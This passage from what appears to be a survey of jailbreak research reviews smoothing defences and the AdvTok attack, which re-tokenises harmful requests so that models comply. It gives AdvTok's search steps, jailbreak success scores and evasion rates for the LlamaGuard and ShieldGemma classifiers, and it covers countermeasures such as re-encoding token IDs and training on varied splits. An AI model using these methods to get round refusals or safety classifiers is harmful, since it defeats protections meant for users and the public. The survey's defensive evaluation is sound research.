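Prose jailbreaks remain the clearest weakness of defences that randomly change characters, since a few wrong letters rarely destroy the meaning of a sentence. *CCJA* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM stops GCG but struggles with CCJA's own coherent prompts and with those of AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve text around the request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes character changes as effective against GCG, but only moderately effective against PAIR and as reducing ordinary performance too much. It proposes random changes that preserve the meaning. An attack on such a defence has to average its loss over whole rewritten sentences.

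Adaptive tests of these defences can still be narrow. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests a newer defence of this type with only an adaptive version of PAIR, on the grounds that the defence isn't differentiable and only gradient-free attacks can adapt to it. But evolutionary search and reinforcement learning are also gradient-free, and Nasr and colleagues had already used both to break other defences. Each could score a candidate by its average result over many runs of the randomised defence. The PAIR test gives a valid upper bound on robustness if its successes are real, but a stronger search might lower that bound considerably.

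### Attackers who choose the tokens

Anyone who runs an open model can feed it token IDs directly. Every sequence of valid IDs is therefore feasible, including those the tokeniser never produces from text, so a search over token IDs is tokenisation-consistent without any check. Geh and colleagues studied how much harm such an attacker can do by splitting a request into different tokens without changing its words, as in the earlier example of "penguin".

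Geh and colleagues first checked whether models still understand text that is tokenised in unusual ways. For 15 multiple-choice questions, they sampled 128 tokenisations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, so splits close to the canonical one kept most of the meaning. For a sample harmful request, the models complied more readily with unusual splits than with the canonical one. Geh and colleagues suggest that models learn the meaning of many splits during pre-training, while the much smaller safety training teaches refusals mainly for canonical ones.

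Their attack, AdvTok, searches for a split that makes the model agree to the request:

1. It starts from one tokenisation of the request.
2. It lists the neighbouring tokenisations, which are those that need two new tokens. Deleting old tokens is free, so `peng` and `uin` are a neighbour of `p` and `enguin`.
3. It computes how likely each neighbour makes an agreeing opening and keeps the best.
4. It repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times.

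Geh and colleagues prove that a chain of such steps connects any two tokenisations of the same text. The search can still miss the best tokenisation because it always takes the step that looks best at the moment.

They tested small versions of three models on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, the largest of the sets. StrongREJECT is a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a reply must give a relevant answer and not refuse to score high. FFA is an attack that uses fixed deceptive templates.

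| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| AdvTok | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| AutoDAN and AdvTok | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

AdvTok was the best single attack on Llama 3 for all three sets of requests. On Gemma 2 it scored below GCG and AutoDAN, and on OLMo 2 it beat GCG but not the other two attacks. Combining AdvTok with AutoDAN's prompts gave the highest score on OLMo 2 but did worse than AdvTok alone on Llama 3, possibly because Llama 3's safety training had included known jailbreaks.

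An average score gives only a rough bound on the ASR. No reply can score more than 1, so at least 27.5 percent of Llama 3's replies to AdvTok scored above 0. If a request counts as broken when any of its 32 replies scores above 0, AdvTok broke at least 27.5 percent of the requests. The robust rate is then at most 72.5 percent against an attacker who can submit token IDs and has 32 tries.

AdvTok sets no such bound for an attacker who can only submit text. Its text is the harmful request itself, so the application tokenises it canonically and the model receives the plain request, which scored 0.023. AutoDAN's prompts can still be submitted as text, but canonical tokenisation removes the new splits, so they should perform like ordinary AutoDAN.

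Geh and colleagues also passed the same splits to two safety classifiers. LlamaGuard missed 3.3 percent of the plain AdvBench requests and 16.2 percent of the re-split ones, while ShieldGemma's misses rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent. These figures matter only where the attacker controls the tokens that the classifier receives, and an attacker who runs the whole system could leave the classifier out. Their prompt injection test, in which new splits raised success rates across 440 combinations of request, injected text and target reply, also requires control of the tokens. The attacker in that test adds token IDs to an honest user's input, which an attacker who only plants text in a web page can't do.

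A service can block the attack by accepting only text, or by decoding and re-encoding any token IDs it receives. Geh and colleagues point out that re-encoding can lose information because several IDs may decode to the same string. Gemma 2, for instance, has 8,381 pairs of IDs that decode identically, including two IDs for the letter q. This could inconvenience users who chose a particular ID on purpose, but it doesn't make the attack possible again, since re-encoding returns the same tokens whichever ID the attacker submitted.

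Neither measure protects a model whose weights are public. But as *Baseline Defenses* notes, an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and does not need adversarial prompts. The bounds for token IDs are therefore most useful for services that keep their weights private but accept token IDs, which some customers need for fine-tuning or computing embeddings.

### Training on varied tokenisations

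If models are weak on unusual splits because training rarely includes them, adding such splits to the training data should help. *Baseline Defenses* had suggested fine-tuning with BPE-dropout for this reason. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tests the general idea, though not on jailbreaking. It mainly uses multiple-choice questions about letters and words, such as which of four words ends in "o" or is the shortest.

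The paper compares several ways of choosing random splits for fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. An earlier method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and splits it in two. It can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution", because the first split would have to produce one of them. The paper's own method, Uniform-K, gives the same probability to every tokenisation of the whole text at a chosen distance, so it can also produce tokens that cross the original boundaries.

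After ordinary fine-tuning, random splits lowered the model's accuracy by 29.8 percentage points. The fall from 94 to 6.1 percent mentioned earlier came from an attack that used Geh and colleagues' search to find the split that most favoured a wrong answer over the right one. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, accuracy under this attack was 69.6 percent, and accuracy on canonical tokens did not fall.

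Testing only on random splits would have missed part of this difference. With enough splits in training, StochasTok reduced the loss from random splits to 0.3 percentage points, but it was still clearly less robust than Uniform-K when an attacker chose the split. Showing the model ten examples with varied splits in the prompt helped only slightly.

The 69.6 percent accuracy is an upper bound, since a better search might find splits that this one missed. The test used 500 questions, which gives 95 percent confidence that accuracy on similar questions is at most about 73 percent when the attacker can choose the tokenisation.

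The paper also derives a theoretical limit on the damage. It defines adversarial risk as the largest change in the model's output that any tokenisation within edit distance $k$ can cause, averaged over the inputs. Its theorem bounds this risk by $B\sqrt{k}$, so quadrupling the edit distance doubles the limit. The constant $B$ is the product of $\sqrt{2}$, the norm of the embedding layer's weight matrix, a number proportional to how sharply the attention block's output can change with its input, and $d^2/(d-1)^2$, where $d$ is the size of the model's internal vectors.

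Like the certificates described earlier, the theorem limits what any attack can achieve. It assumes a model with a single layer, embeddings of limited size, and activation functions that never enlarge a difference between two inputs. The Llama model in the experiments has many layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any of the accuracies above. The formula doesn't include the training method, which can lower the limit only by changing the weights. In line with this, the embeddings of neighbouring tokenisations in the paper's experiments were closer together after training on varied splits.

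Against attackers who can only submit text, this training would matter most if the service also split text at random, as with BPE-dropout. The training might then prevent the rise in compliance that *Baseline Defenses* observed on Vicuna. Testing this would require harmful requests instead of letter questions, and an attack that minimises the expected loss over the service's own random splits.
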